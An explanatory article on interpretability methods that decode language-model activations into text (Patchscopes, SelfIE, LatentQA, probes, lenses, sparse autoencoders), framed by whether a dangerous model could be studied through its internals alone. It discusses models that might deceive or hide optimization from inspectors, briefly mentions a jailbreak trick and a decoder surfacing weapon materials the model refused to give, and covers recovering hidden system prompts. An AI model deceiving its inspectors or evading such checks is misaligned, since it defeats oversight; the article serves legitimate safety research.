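# Decoding a language model's activations into text, and what this means for studying dangerous models through their internals alone

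## Studying a dangerous model without letting it write

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. While it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those numbers encode. Since 2024 they have built tools that turn the numbers into English sentences. These tools use a language model to write the sentences, usually the model under study or a copy of it with some extra training.

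An older idea in AI safety is that if a model seems too dangerous to use, researchers could still examine its internals without ever letting it write anything. Tools that decode those internals into sentences complicate this idea when the same model writes the sentences, because the model is then producing text. How far this undermines the idea depends partly on how a language model computes and when in that computation text first appears.

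### How a language model computes, and when it writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Almost every current chatbot uses the transformer architecture, whose layers have two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "she" can include information from a name ten words earlier. The second, a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately, and researchers have traced some of a model's recall of facts to it.

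Both parts add their results to the vectors they read, and neither overwrites them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update at layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds the vectors at every position after layer ℓ, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers so far have added. From here on, an activation means one of these vectors, computed at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token document gives 60,000 activations in a model with 60 layers.

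To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last position's vector after the final layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The computation from input tokens to scores is called a forward pass, and it produces no new text. Writing begins with sampling, when a short program outside the network draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. An answer of several hundred words requires several hundred repetitions of this process.

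Researchers can run the forward pass and skip the sampling. They give the model a passage that they wrote or found, save the activations and discard the next-token scores. If they only want layer 40, they can stop the computation there, because later layers don't affect earlier ones. This gives them activations for every position in the passage without the model generating any text.

Researchers routinely collect a model's activations without having it write anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) collected their training activations by running existing text through the model they wanted to study. They sampled text only afterwards, when a second network wrote descriptions of those activations.

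Activations collected from other people's text record only what a model computes while it reads. A computation that arises only after two pages of the model's own reasoning will not appear unless researchers supply two similar pages. They can use transcripts written by another, safer model, but they may not know how well these substitute for the model's own reasoning.

### Microscope AI

In the AI safety literature, learning from a model by looking inside it instead of using its outputs is called microscope AI. The idea comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI at the time. The best-known account is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which is based on long conversations with Olah. Hubinger warns that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

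According to Hubinger, Olah complained that people worried about AI had accepted too quickly that someone must build agents, systems that take actions in the world. Developers could instead train a model only to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people act on the findings.

Olah contrasted this with "oracle" or "tool" AI, which also takes no actions of its own but which people value for its answers. Google Translate is a tool in this sense because people use it to get translations. The microscope counterpart would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. A linguist might learn a good deal from that interface without asking for a translation.

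Of four ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, Olah ranked microscopes last in importance, behind auditing models before release, and was betting on the other three. Olah mostly agreed that agents would outcompete microscopes, except in a world where one AI coalition had a long lead over the next and could stay with microscopes for a while.

The idea also depends on very good tools. Olah thought that with enough effort, researchers could translate a whole network into code that humans understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Olah also guessed that models' concepts would become easier to interpret as the models approached human ability, and after that become alien, though still crisp. This would be a problem for anyone studying a very capable and dangerous model, since the model may hold concepts for which English has no words. Barez and colleagues cite more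 recent work that also raises the possibility that some internal computations have no faithful description in natural language.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a procedure with two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data of interest, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use the tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

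The second step rests on the observation that people who look inside a model can learn about the world as well as about the model. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), Hubinger suggested that people could look inside a model to learn how AI training works, then use that knowledge to build a better system.

Most of the safety depends on the condition in the first step. Optimization here means an internal search for whatever best serves some goal. A network that runs such a search has a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. It might deceive the people inspecting it, while a pure predictor would have no reason to.

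Hubinger saw two problems with the condition. First, prediction and optimization may not be cleanly separable. A good enough model of the world can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?", and it is hard to see how it could do so without searching for that action. The second problem is practical. A model might start to optimize, and to deceive, before the available tools could detect the change.

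The paper is more hopeful than Olah was about how useful this approach would be. Better-informed people might be enough where decisions are few and important, such as in running a company or directing research, but they would not be enough for fine motor control or for small decisions so numerous that nobody could afford to hire people to make them.

By 2025 the idea of microscope AI had become respectable and had mostly lost its connection with danger. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats it as a method of scientific discovery, in which researchers train a network on a data set and then inspect it for patterns that people have missed. The paper lists several cases where this has worked. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. Others trained an image network on defendants'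 mugshots and judges' decisions to learn which facial features sway judges. Another group found previously unknown visual features of immune cells that predict which proteins the cells express.

Another case on the list used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects. The model had to write out the graph, which made it a tool in Olah's sense, so the reviewers are using "microscope AI" more loosely than the term was first used. Sharkey and colleagues add that most scientists cannot yet use microscope AI, because it takes a rare combination of skills in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

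### From microscope AI to internals-only study

Internals-only study here means examining a model's weights and activations without sampling text from that model, called the studied model. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they don't change with the input. A text channel is any route by which free text generated with the studied model's weights reaches a person or another system. Internals-only study tries to block every such channel.

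For years, TIME reported, people learned about a new model's abilities and risks mainly by chatting with it, an approach that fails if the model is capable enough to deceive them. Deception is one reason to study a model without letting it write. Its text may also persuade whoever reads it, contain dangerous knowledge such as how to make a weapon, or pass into other AI systems as instructions or training data.

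Studying a dangerous model only through its internals keeps the second of Hubinger's steps but has to do without the first. Microscope AI starts with a model that inspection has shown to be a harmless predictor, whereas this approach starts with one that has failed that inspection, or that nobody trusts the tools to clear. The protection then has to come from preventing the model from writing text, so it matters what kind of output the tools produce. Neither of Hubinger's texts discusses this. Olah's tools at the time mostly produced pictures, such as images of what activates a neuron in an image network, and these don't raise the question of who wrote the output.

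### Reading activations without generating text

Researchers cannot interpret raw activations directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a model's internal state as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". Examining the numbers one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the widely held superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so they spread each concept over many numbers. Researchers therefore need a tool to interpret activations, and three older ones work without generating free-form text: the linear probe, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder.

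**Linear probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation $h$ and predicts one property of the text behind it:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

The researcher collects activations from passages with and without the property, such as truthful and deceptive answers, and fits $W$ and $b$ to tell them apart. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new activation points in that direction. The function $g$ turns this measurement into a probability, a single number that seems about as safe to read as anything from a dangerous model could be.

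A researcher can use a number to answer only a question they thought of beforehand, and only if labelled examples exist, so numbers are poorly suited to studying a model whose dangers are partly unknown.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking a probe by training a second one on random labels and subtracting the second probe's accuracy from the first's. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy may come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

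A harder problem is that a property can be present in an activation and play no part in what the model does next. Researchers can test for this by deleting the probe's direction $w$ from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and watching whether the model gets worse at a task. If it does, the information mattered, provided that the deletion removed nothing else. If it does not, the model may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues count the use of probing results to judge whether a model is safe among the inappropriate uses of the method, while they approve of probes for early detection and triage.

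**The logit lens.** An anonymous researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020, and it requires no training. It takes an activation from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary at a given layer, so a researcher can follow a prediction as it forms across layers. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rise to first place at the last layer. The lens displays words, but the model generates no text because nobody samples from the ranking or feeds a token back in.

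Middle layers need not store information in the format that the output matrix requires, and decoding early layers often gives noise. The "tuned lens" adds a learned correction for each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, fitted so that the result matches the model's final prediction. This makes the rankings less noisy, but it also pulls them towards the model's final output and away from the intermediate steps that the method was meant to reveal.

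A version from 2026, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a middle-layer activation would alter the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over many prompts. It uses that average to translate the activation before ranking the tokens. It has been useful for tasks with several steps of reasoning. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings are most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

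All three lenses are limited to single tokens. If a lens shows "photo", the model may be representing photoperiodism, photography or a photo, and there is no way to tell which from the lens alone.

**Sparse autoencoders.** The aim here is to break an activation into parts that each mean one thing. An encoder $E$ maps the activation to a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

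$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to a feature, a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and many features respond to something recognisable. The main advantage over probes is that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

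However, the decomposition loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The features don't capture whatever accounts for the difference.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one. A researcher looking for a rare and dangerous disposition could easily be using an autoencoder that lacks a good feature for it, without knowing. Features can also have smaller gaps. One for "begins with e" may not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that case.

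Someone then has to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this happens only after training, when a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. A description that works well on one set of passages may fail on another. Sharkey and colleagues report that annotators gave the same direction in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from.

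The number of feature readings is also daunting. Common settings allow 32 to 150 active features per activation, so a 1,000-token transcript read at a single layer yields at least 32,000 readings to interpret.

### Why researchers wanted sentences

The older tools are still useful, and probes in particular are fast and need little compute. But turning their output into a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test" takes a good deal of skilled work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces one of the new decoding tools, acknowledges that the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves" and that trained researchers have to interpret their output.

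In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' more technical account of this limitation, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder both express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list (tokens for the logit lens, features for the autoencoder), which leaves out how the items relate. If a reading shows "exam", "user" and "suspicion" all active at once, the model may suspect the user of setting it an exam, or it may be reading about a user whom a teacher suspects of cheating in one. Anyone trying to decide whether the model is dangerous needs to distinguish between these two cases.

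A sentence can express who suspects whom. Language models write sentences well and already compute with activation vectors, so researchers began inserting activations into a language model's computation and prompting it to describe their content.

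## Patchscopes and SelfIE: decoding activations without training

A language model that can summarise a paragraph might also be able to summarise one of its own activations, if someone puts the activation where the paragraph would go. In 2024, two research groups found that this works to some extent without extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for the method, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) presents a version that asks a chatbot for a summary.

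Both methods use two model runs. In the first, the studied model reads some text and the researcher saves one of its activations. In the second, a language model reads a short prompt written by the researcher, who injects the saved activation by replacing one of the model's own with it. The model that receives the activation and writes about it is called the decoder (unrelated to the decoder half of a sparse autoencoder). In most of the 2024 experiments, the studied model was its own decoder, which is called self-decoding.

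### How a Patchscope works

Ghandeharioun and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Run the studied model on a source prompt and save the activation at a chosen layer and position.
2. Transform the activation if necessary, for example to fit a decoder that uses longer vectors.
3. Run the decoder on an inspection prompt, as far as a chosen layer.
4. Replace the decoder's activation at a chosen position with the saved one, and let the computation continue.

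If the researcher wants sentences, the decoder then samples tokens as usual. The researcher sets the question with the inspection prompt. It can be about one fact, as in "The largest city in x" with the injection at "x", or more open, as in "Tell me facts about x".

Four choices pick out the activation to study: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the studied model $\mathcal{M}$ and the layer $\ell$. Five more describe how to read it: the inspection prompt $T$, the position $i^*$, a mapping function $f$, the decoder $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the layer $\ell^*$. The injection itself is

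$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where the bar marks an activation of the decoder. In the simplest case $f$ is the identity function, which leaves the vector as it is.

Only this one vector passes from the first run to the second, so the decoder cannot access the source prompt. However, the decoder's remaining layers can add information that the activation did not contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that a Patchscope shows what a model can decode from an activation with the help of those layers. Later researchers have tested how much of the answer comes from the decoder itself.

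The logit lens is a special case of a Patchscope in which the studied model is its own decoder and the vector is injected unchanged at the last layer, $\ell^* = L$. The only remaining step is to multiply by the unembedding matrix. The vector has no further layers in which to interact with the inspection prompt, so the prompt's wording makes no difference. The tuned lens is the same except that $f$ is a learned matrix and offset. Neither lens involves sampling, so a Patchscope doesn't have to generate text, though most of the interest in the method came from versions that do.

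### One name, decoded layer by layer

In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot from 2023, decodes its own activations for the name "Diana, Princess of Wales".

The researcher first runs Vicuna on the name alone and saves the activations at the last token, where models tend to assemble a name's meaning. This step is an ordinary forward pass and generates no text.

The inspection prompt is a list of names with short descriptions. It starts with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with an "x" that has no description. The researcher runs Vicuna on this list and, at the chosen layer, replaces the activation at "x" with the one saved from the same layer of the first run. The later layers process the saved activation, and the last one produces scores for the next token.

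Up to this point Vicuna has still written nothing, and the researcher could stop and read the scores. **The studied model begins to generate when a program samples a token from those scores and appends it to the prompt.** From then on, each new token depends on the injected activation and also on the words that Vicuna has already written. The results for the first six layers were:

| Layer | What Vicuna wrote about "x" |
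|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | A title for the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work |

In the earliest layers, the activation seems to represent only the last word, "Wales". It then represents "Princess of Wales", and by layer 6 the whole name. A probe could have shown this only if someone had thought of "country in Europe" as a category beforehand, and the logit lens works poorly in early layers.

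Descriptions like the one from layer 6 need careful reading because the same text could arise in two ways. The activation may contain Diana's dates, or it may contain just enough to identify her, with Vicuna recalling the dates from its weights as it writes.

For other names, the descriptions change less predictably across layers. For "Will Smith", Vicuna first described the Smithsonian museums, while another model, Pythia 12B, first described the gun maker Smith & Wesson. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia described Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash, and then, at layer 5, Alexander himself.

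Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the exercise with 400 names, half very well known and half obscure, and measured how many words the decoded descriptions shared with Wikipedia's. For the Vicuna models, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for obscure names, which the models probably knew less about.

### What Patchscopes could read in 2024

The paper's main comparison with probes used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 12 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a Wikipedia passage and injected it into a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They counted the output as correct if the right answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. The Patchscope did significantly better than a trained probe on six of the 12 tasks and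 significantly worse on one.

| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Solid, liquid or gas | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

These numbers somewhat overstate the Patchscope's advantage over the probe. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe that must choose among many possible answers. The probe also had only one guess per activation, whereas the researchers injected each activation at every layer of the decoder in turn and counted the Patchscope as successful if any resulting text contained the answer.

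The choice of layer greatly affected accuracy. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated six of the tasks with newer models. When they counted a correct answer at any decoder layer as a success, Patchscopes averaged 38% with Llama-3.1-8B and 27% with Ministral-8B. When they took Llama's activations only from layer 15 and injected them only at the first layer, accuracy on the six tasks fell to between 4% and 22%. Someone studying an unfamiliar model does not know the answer in advance, so they cannot tell which layer gave it.

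A second experiment tested how early a model determines its next word. The inspection prompt was a list of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?", designed to make the decoder name whatever is at the question mark. The researchers injected activations from intermediate layers and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the model's eventual prediction. From layer 10 onwards, this method beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models tested (LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B), by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. It needed only the scores for a single token and generated no text.

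The decoder can also be a different model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues injected activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, after fitting a matrix and an offset to convert between the two models' vectors, which does require some training. Vicuna 13B generally described both famous and obscure names better than Vicuna 7B did when decoding its own activations. Using a larger decoder didn't help with the Pythia models, because the smaller model was already better at describing names.

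The models in these pairs came from the same family. When Li and colleagues injected Llama activations into Ministral, a model from a different developer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 14%. Llama's accuracy on its own activations was only 4% to 22% with the same two layers, so the low accuracy reflects the weakness of a fixed pair of layers more than the difference between families. A separate decoder is relevant to safety because it would keep the studied model from writing.

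Injecting an activation can change a model's answer as well as reveal what the activation represents. Vicuna 13B could sometimes answer two questions separately but not when they were combined. For example, it could say who created Visual Basic and who ran Microsoft, but could not name "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the activation at the end of this question, which probably represented Microsoft, and used it to replace the activation at the word "of" in "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, Vicuna answered 19.6% correctly without help, 35.7% when told to think step by step, and 50% with the injection.

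This comparison is also uneven, because the researchers counted a success if any combination of layers produced the right answer, knew where each question split into two parts, and gave the step-by-step version only 20 tokens. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

### SelfIE: asking a chatbot to summarise an activation

Chen and colleagues started from the observation that chatbots are good at summarising a message. Their inspection prompt imitates a conversation in which the user's message consists of a placeholder token, repeated five times. The assistant's reply has already begun: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The researchers run the model on this prompt and, at layer 3, overwrite all five placeholder activations with the saved one:

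$$\bar{h}_s^{3} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} \quad \text{for each placeholder position } s$$

The model then completes the reply, which is the description of the activation. In the Patchscopes notation, SelfIE is the case where the studied model is also the decoder, the vector stays unchanged and $\ell^* = 3$, whichever layer the activation came from. Chen and colleagues suspected that inserting an activation at a different layer would work because all layers add to the same residual stream and so may share a common format.

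The reply can be as long as the model likes, and it often continues past anything the activation contains. If the decoded text is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may represent only the mountain, and the rest may be what a language model tends to write after its name. The paper offers a partial check, a relevancy score for each token $t_j$ of the reply:

$$\text{score}_j = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

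Here $I$ is the inspection prompt, $t_{<j}$ is the reply so far and $h$ is the injected activation. A high score means the injection made the token more likely, while a low score means the model would probably have written it anyway, given the words before it.

The main test used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. The model read a passage about opening drawers and walking through doors, and the researchers decoded its activation for one object to find, for instance, whether a wooden door was open or closed. On 3,400 examples, the decoded answers were right 60–80% of the time, with higher accuracy for activations from later layers. Guessing between the two options would have been right about half the time. The decoded answers were about as accurate as those of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

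The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2 did worse, mostly because they more often failed to choose one of the two options as instructed. The 7B model failed to choose in 27% of its replies, the 13B model in 18% and the 70B model in 4%. Among replies that did choose, the three models were about equally accurate. Much of the apparent benefit of size therefore came from following the inspection prompt more reliably. Newer models follow instructions far better than any LLaMA-2 model.

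The paper also includes readings of individual prompts. In one, a string of exclamation marks helped trick the model into answering a harmful request, and the decoded text described urgency and a user in crisis. In another, the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, yet many of its activations decoded to the materials for one. A decoder can evidently output information that the same model refuses to give in conversation. These readings are suggestive, but Chen and colleagues had no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare them with.

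### Using decoded activations to edit a model

Once researchers can describe activations in words, they can look for one with the meaning they want and train the model to produce it. Chen and colleagues call this Supervised Control. They choose a layer $f_\theta^\ell$ and a target vector $v$ that decodes to the desired description, then adjust the layer's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\left(v - f_\theta^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1})_i\right)^2.$$

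Each edit requires gradients for just one layer, so it takes seconds or minutes. In one demonstration, an edit to layer 3 made a question about a Molotov cocktail produce an activation that decoded as a user asking for a drink. The model then treated the Molotov cocktail as a drink when reasoning about related situations.

In a larger test, the model was prompted to value humans above aliens. Before the edit, it gave priority to humans in all 100 scenarios. After two updates to layer 6, based on a single pair of activations, it treated humans and aliens equally in 96. The same edit with randomly chosen activations produced this result only once in 100, so choosing the activations by their decoded meaning mattered.

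On 844 simple facts, such edits succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 51% for ROME, an established method for editing facts. They also carried over to rephrased questions slightly more often (36% compared with 33%). ROME was at a disadvantage because the researchers had the resources to run it only on the last few layers.

Their other method, Reinforcement Control, doesn't need a target. The model decodes one of its activations $\tilde{h}$, and an evaluator reads the text and assigns a reward $R$ of −1 if it is harmful and +1 if not. Training then reduces

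$$\mathcal{L} = -R \cdot \frac{\tilde{h}^\top \mathrm{sg}(\tilde{h})}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(\tilde{h}) \rVert^2},$$

where sg means that training treats the vector as a constant. A reward of −1 pushes the layer away from producing that activation, and +1 reinforces it.

The researchers applied this to layer 15 with one question, how to build a Molotov cocktail, and made eight updates. They then tried 388 other harmful requests, using a trick that had previously obtained a harmful answer 89% of the time. The rate fell to 4.4%, and the model still got 96% of the 844 facts right. They used only that trick, so the result doesn't show that the edited model would resist other tricks.

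LLaMA both generated and evaluated the descriptions in this experiment. This text determined how the model's weights changed, even if no person read it, so anyone trying to block every text channel from a dangerous model would have to include this one.

### Where training-free decoding breaks down

A decoder without special training has not processed injected activations before. Its early layers normally contain vectors that it computed from ordinary tokens, and the researcher replaces one of these with a vector from a different layer, text or even model. Barez and colleagues consider this the key limitation of Patchscopes. The injection can put the decoder in states unlike any it reached in training, and its description may then distort or omit what the activation contains.

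Changing only the length of the injected vector can change the answer. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) injected the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature at three lengths. The feature responds to event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. The untrained model described it as "a small hill or mound of earth", then as a device that detects events, and then as a formal meeting.

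All three descriptions were fluent, but only the one about detecting events was close to correct. A fluent claim that is not true of the activation, or of the text that produced it, is a confabulation. The right length varies from vector to vector, and researchers can't tell from a description's wording whether they used the wrong one.

Researchers have tried simple corrections. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) rescales each vector to the typical length of activations at that layer. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies vectors before injecting them, partly to read the outputs of MLP layers, which Patchscopes and similar methods rarely decode successfully.

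Sometimes the decoder describes the inspection prompt instead of the activation. When Vicuna decoded "Paris Hilton", it first described a type of pasta, then the hotel chain and, at layers 5 and 6, the celebrity. From layer 7 it wrote descriptions such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which described the letter "x", the prompt's placeholder for the activation. An injection at layer 7 leaves the original "x" in place in the layers below, so the tokens that follow can still draw on it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and it may explain why their descriptions got worse after the first few layers.

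The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of examples in the prompt matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried five random sets of examples in their repetition prompt with LLaMA2 and got similar results, especially in the upper layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the same kind of prompt and found that the choice of examples strongly affected the output and often introduced artefacts. It injected the difference between two models' activations, which is probably a stranger input for the decoder than a normal activation.

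In the GPT-J experiments, decoding worked best when activations were both taken from and injected into early or middle layers. Late-layer activations mostly encode predictions of the next token, so facts about the subject are harder to extract from them. Injecting at a late layer leaves the decoder too few layers to use the vector. SelfIE similarly found better accuracy when injecting before layer 20 of LLaMA's 80.

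**Whole documents.** In September 2026, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku tested the approach on scientific abstracts, which are harder to decode than a name. Their paper, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, studies a network that converts a document into a small add-on to a model's weights, so that the model can answer questions as if the document were in its prompt. For comparison, they averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over each of 500 abstracts, injected each average into the same model and had it generate text.

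When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. The researchers then used a prompt that invited it to continue a scientific abstract. This brought out some information about the topic, but 100 of the 500 decodes collapsed into repetition, compared with one of 500 for the add-ons. The researchers correctly matched 6.0% of the decoded texts to their sources among 100 abstracts from the same subfield, compared with 91.8% for the add-ons and 1% by chance.

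The result is weak evidence about decoding one activation at a time. The input was an average over a whole abstract, which is blurrier than the single-token activations for which Patchscopes was designed, and the add-ons came from a network trained for this purpose. Mansuri and colleagues say that the result does not rule out other ways of decoding activations. Repetitive output is at least easy to recognize as a failure, unlike the confident description of a small hill.

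Pepper and colleagues measured how much the untrained method misses by keeping the decoder fixed and training only the mapping function $f$. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for prompts about some 50,000 Wikipedia topics and subtracted the average, so that each vector represented mainly its topic. On topics held back from training, the untrained method's description matched the right topic better than any other 1.3% of the time, even with six vector lengths to choose from. Using a trained matrix and offset as $f$ raised this to 93.7%. A much smaller mapping, $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, with only 4,097 trained numbers, reached 79.4%.

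The model's weights were the same in every case, so most of the information that the untrained method missed was in the activations. The model could decode it into text once the vector was in a suitable form.

They also tested whether decoding could reveal a reasoning step that a model never writes down. Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. The researchers took 500 such questions and decoded the activation at every layer and token ten times. The missing name appeared somewhere in the decoded text for 56% of the questions with the untrained method and for 91% with the small trained mapping.

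That procedure produces 4,800 descriptions for a 15-token question and a model with 32 layers. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about one description in 260 contained the name without training, compared with one in 23 after training. The researchers knew which name to search for, but someone studying a dangerous model usually would not, and would have to read thousands of sentences written by that model to find the few that mattered.

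## LatentQA and Activation Oracles: training a model to answer questions about activations

Pepper and colleagues' small mapping adjusts the activation and leaves the decoder unchanged. Researchers can also train the decoder itself to handle injected activations as an ordinary kind of input. This requires many activations, each paired with a question and a correct answer. Researchers can't read the correct answer directly from the activation, so they have to set up situations in which they already know it.

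### LatentQA: known answers from hidden instructions

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task of answering open questions about activations and introduced a way to produce training data for it. They give the studied model an instruction and then ask the decoder about the instruction's effects. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Suppose the studied model reads "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", followed by the reply "It be blue, matey". The researchers save its activations and attach the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate", forming a triplet of activation, question and answer. They know the answer because of the sentence "Imagine you are a pirate", which Pan and colleagues call the control prompt. Without a control prompt, most prompts lead to replies in the model's usual style, which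 leave little to ask about.

To build the dataset, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote several thousand control prompts, expanded each one into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Some questions are about what the instruction was, while others are about what follows from it, such as what a pirate's goal would be. The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt.

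In early experiments the decoder often failed on anything unlike its training data. Pan and colleagues suspected that it was scoring well in training by copying words from the activations, since an activation taken at the word "pirate" still contains that word in an almost raw form. They therefore withheld the control prompt's activations in part of the training data and supplied only those from the later question about the sky, which still carry information about the pirate because attention has moved it there. The full training set mixes activations from the control prompt, from the user's question, and from the question together with the reply.

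The decoder starts as a copy of the studied model, which in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers take activations $h$ from layer 15, inject them at layer 0 of the copy, add the question $q$, and train the copy to give the known answer $a$ by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log P_\phi(a \mid h, q).$$

The trainable weights $\phi$ form a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Training teaches the decoder to process a vector from a much later layer than the one where it is injected. Injecting the vector early leaves nearly the whole network to process it.

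### Reading and steering with the same decoder

Pan and colleagues first tested whether the decoder could uncover a hidden system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. They told Llama to pretend to be a certain person and then had it respond to ordinary requests. The 25 easy personas were fictional characters, scientists and politicians, and the 25 hard ones were all scientists. None of them appeared in the decoder's training data.

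The decoder received activations only from the user's side of the conversation. It had to name the persona or, for the scientists, the persona's most famous discovery, and GPT-4 then matched the decoder's answer to a name on the list. For comparison, GPT-4 also guessed the persona from the text of the conversation, including Llama's replies. The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. It beat SelfIE, the untrained method, by 76 and 77.3 points respectively.

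In one conversation, Llama was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker. The hint fits Alan Turing just as well, and GPT-4 could not tell which of the two Llama was playing, while the decoder's answer pointed to Shannon. However, Llama had read Shannon's name in its instructions and GPT-4 had not. The experiment shows that the decoder can use activations to recover an instruction that isn't clear from the conversation, but not that it can find something that was never in the text Llama read.

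A second test used the kind of simple facts that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used to test Patchscopes, such as which sport an athlete plays. Although the decoder had not been trained on this task, it was on average 38.2 points more accurate than earlier decoding methods and 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes.

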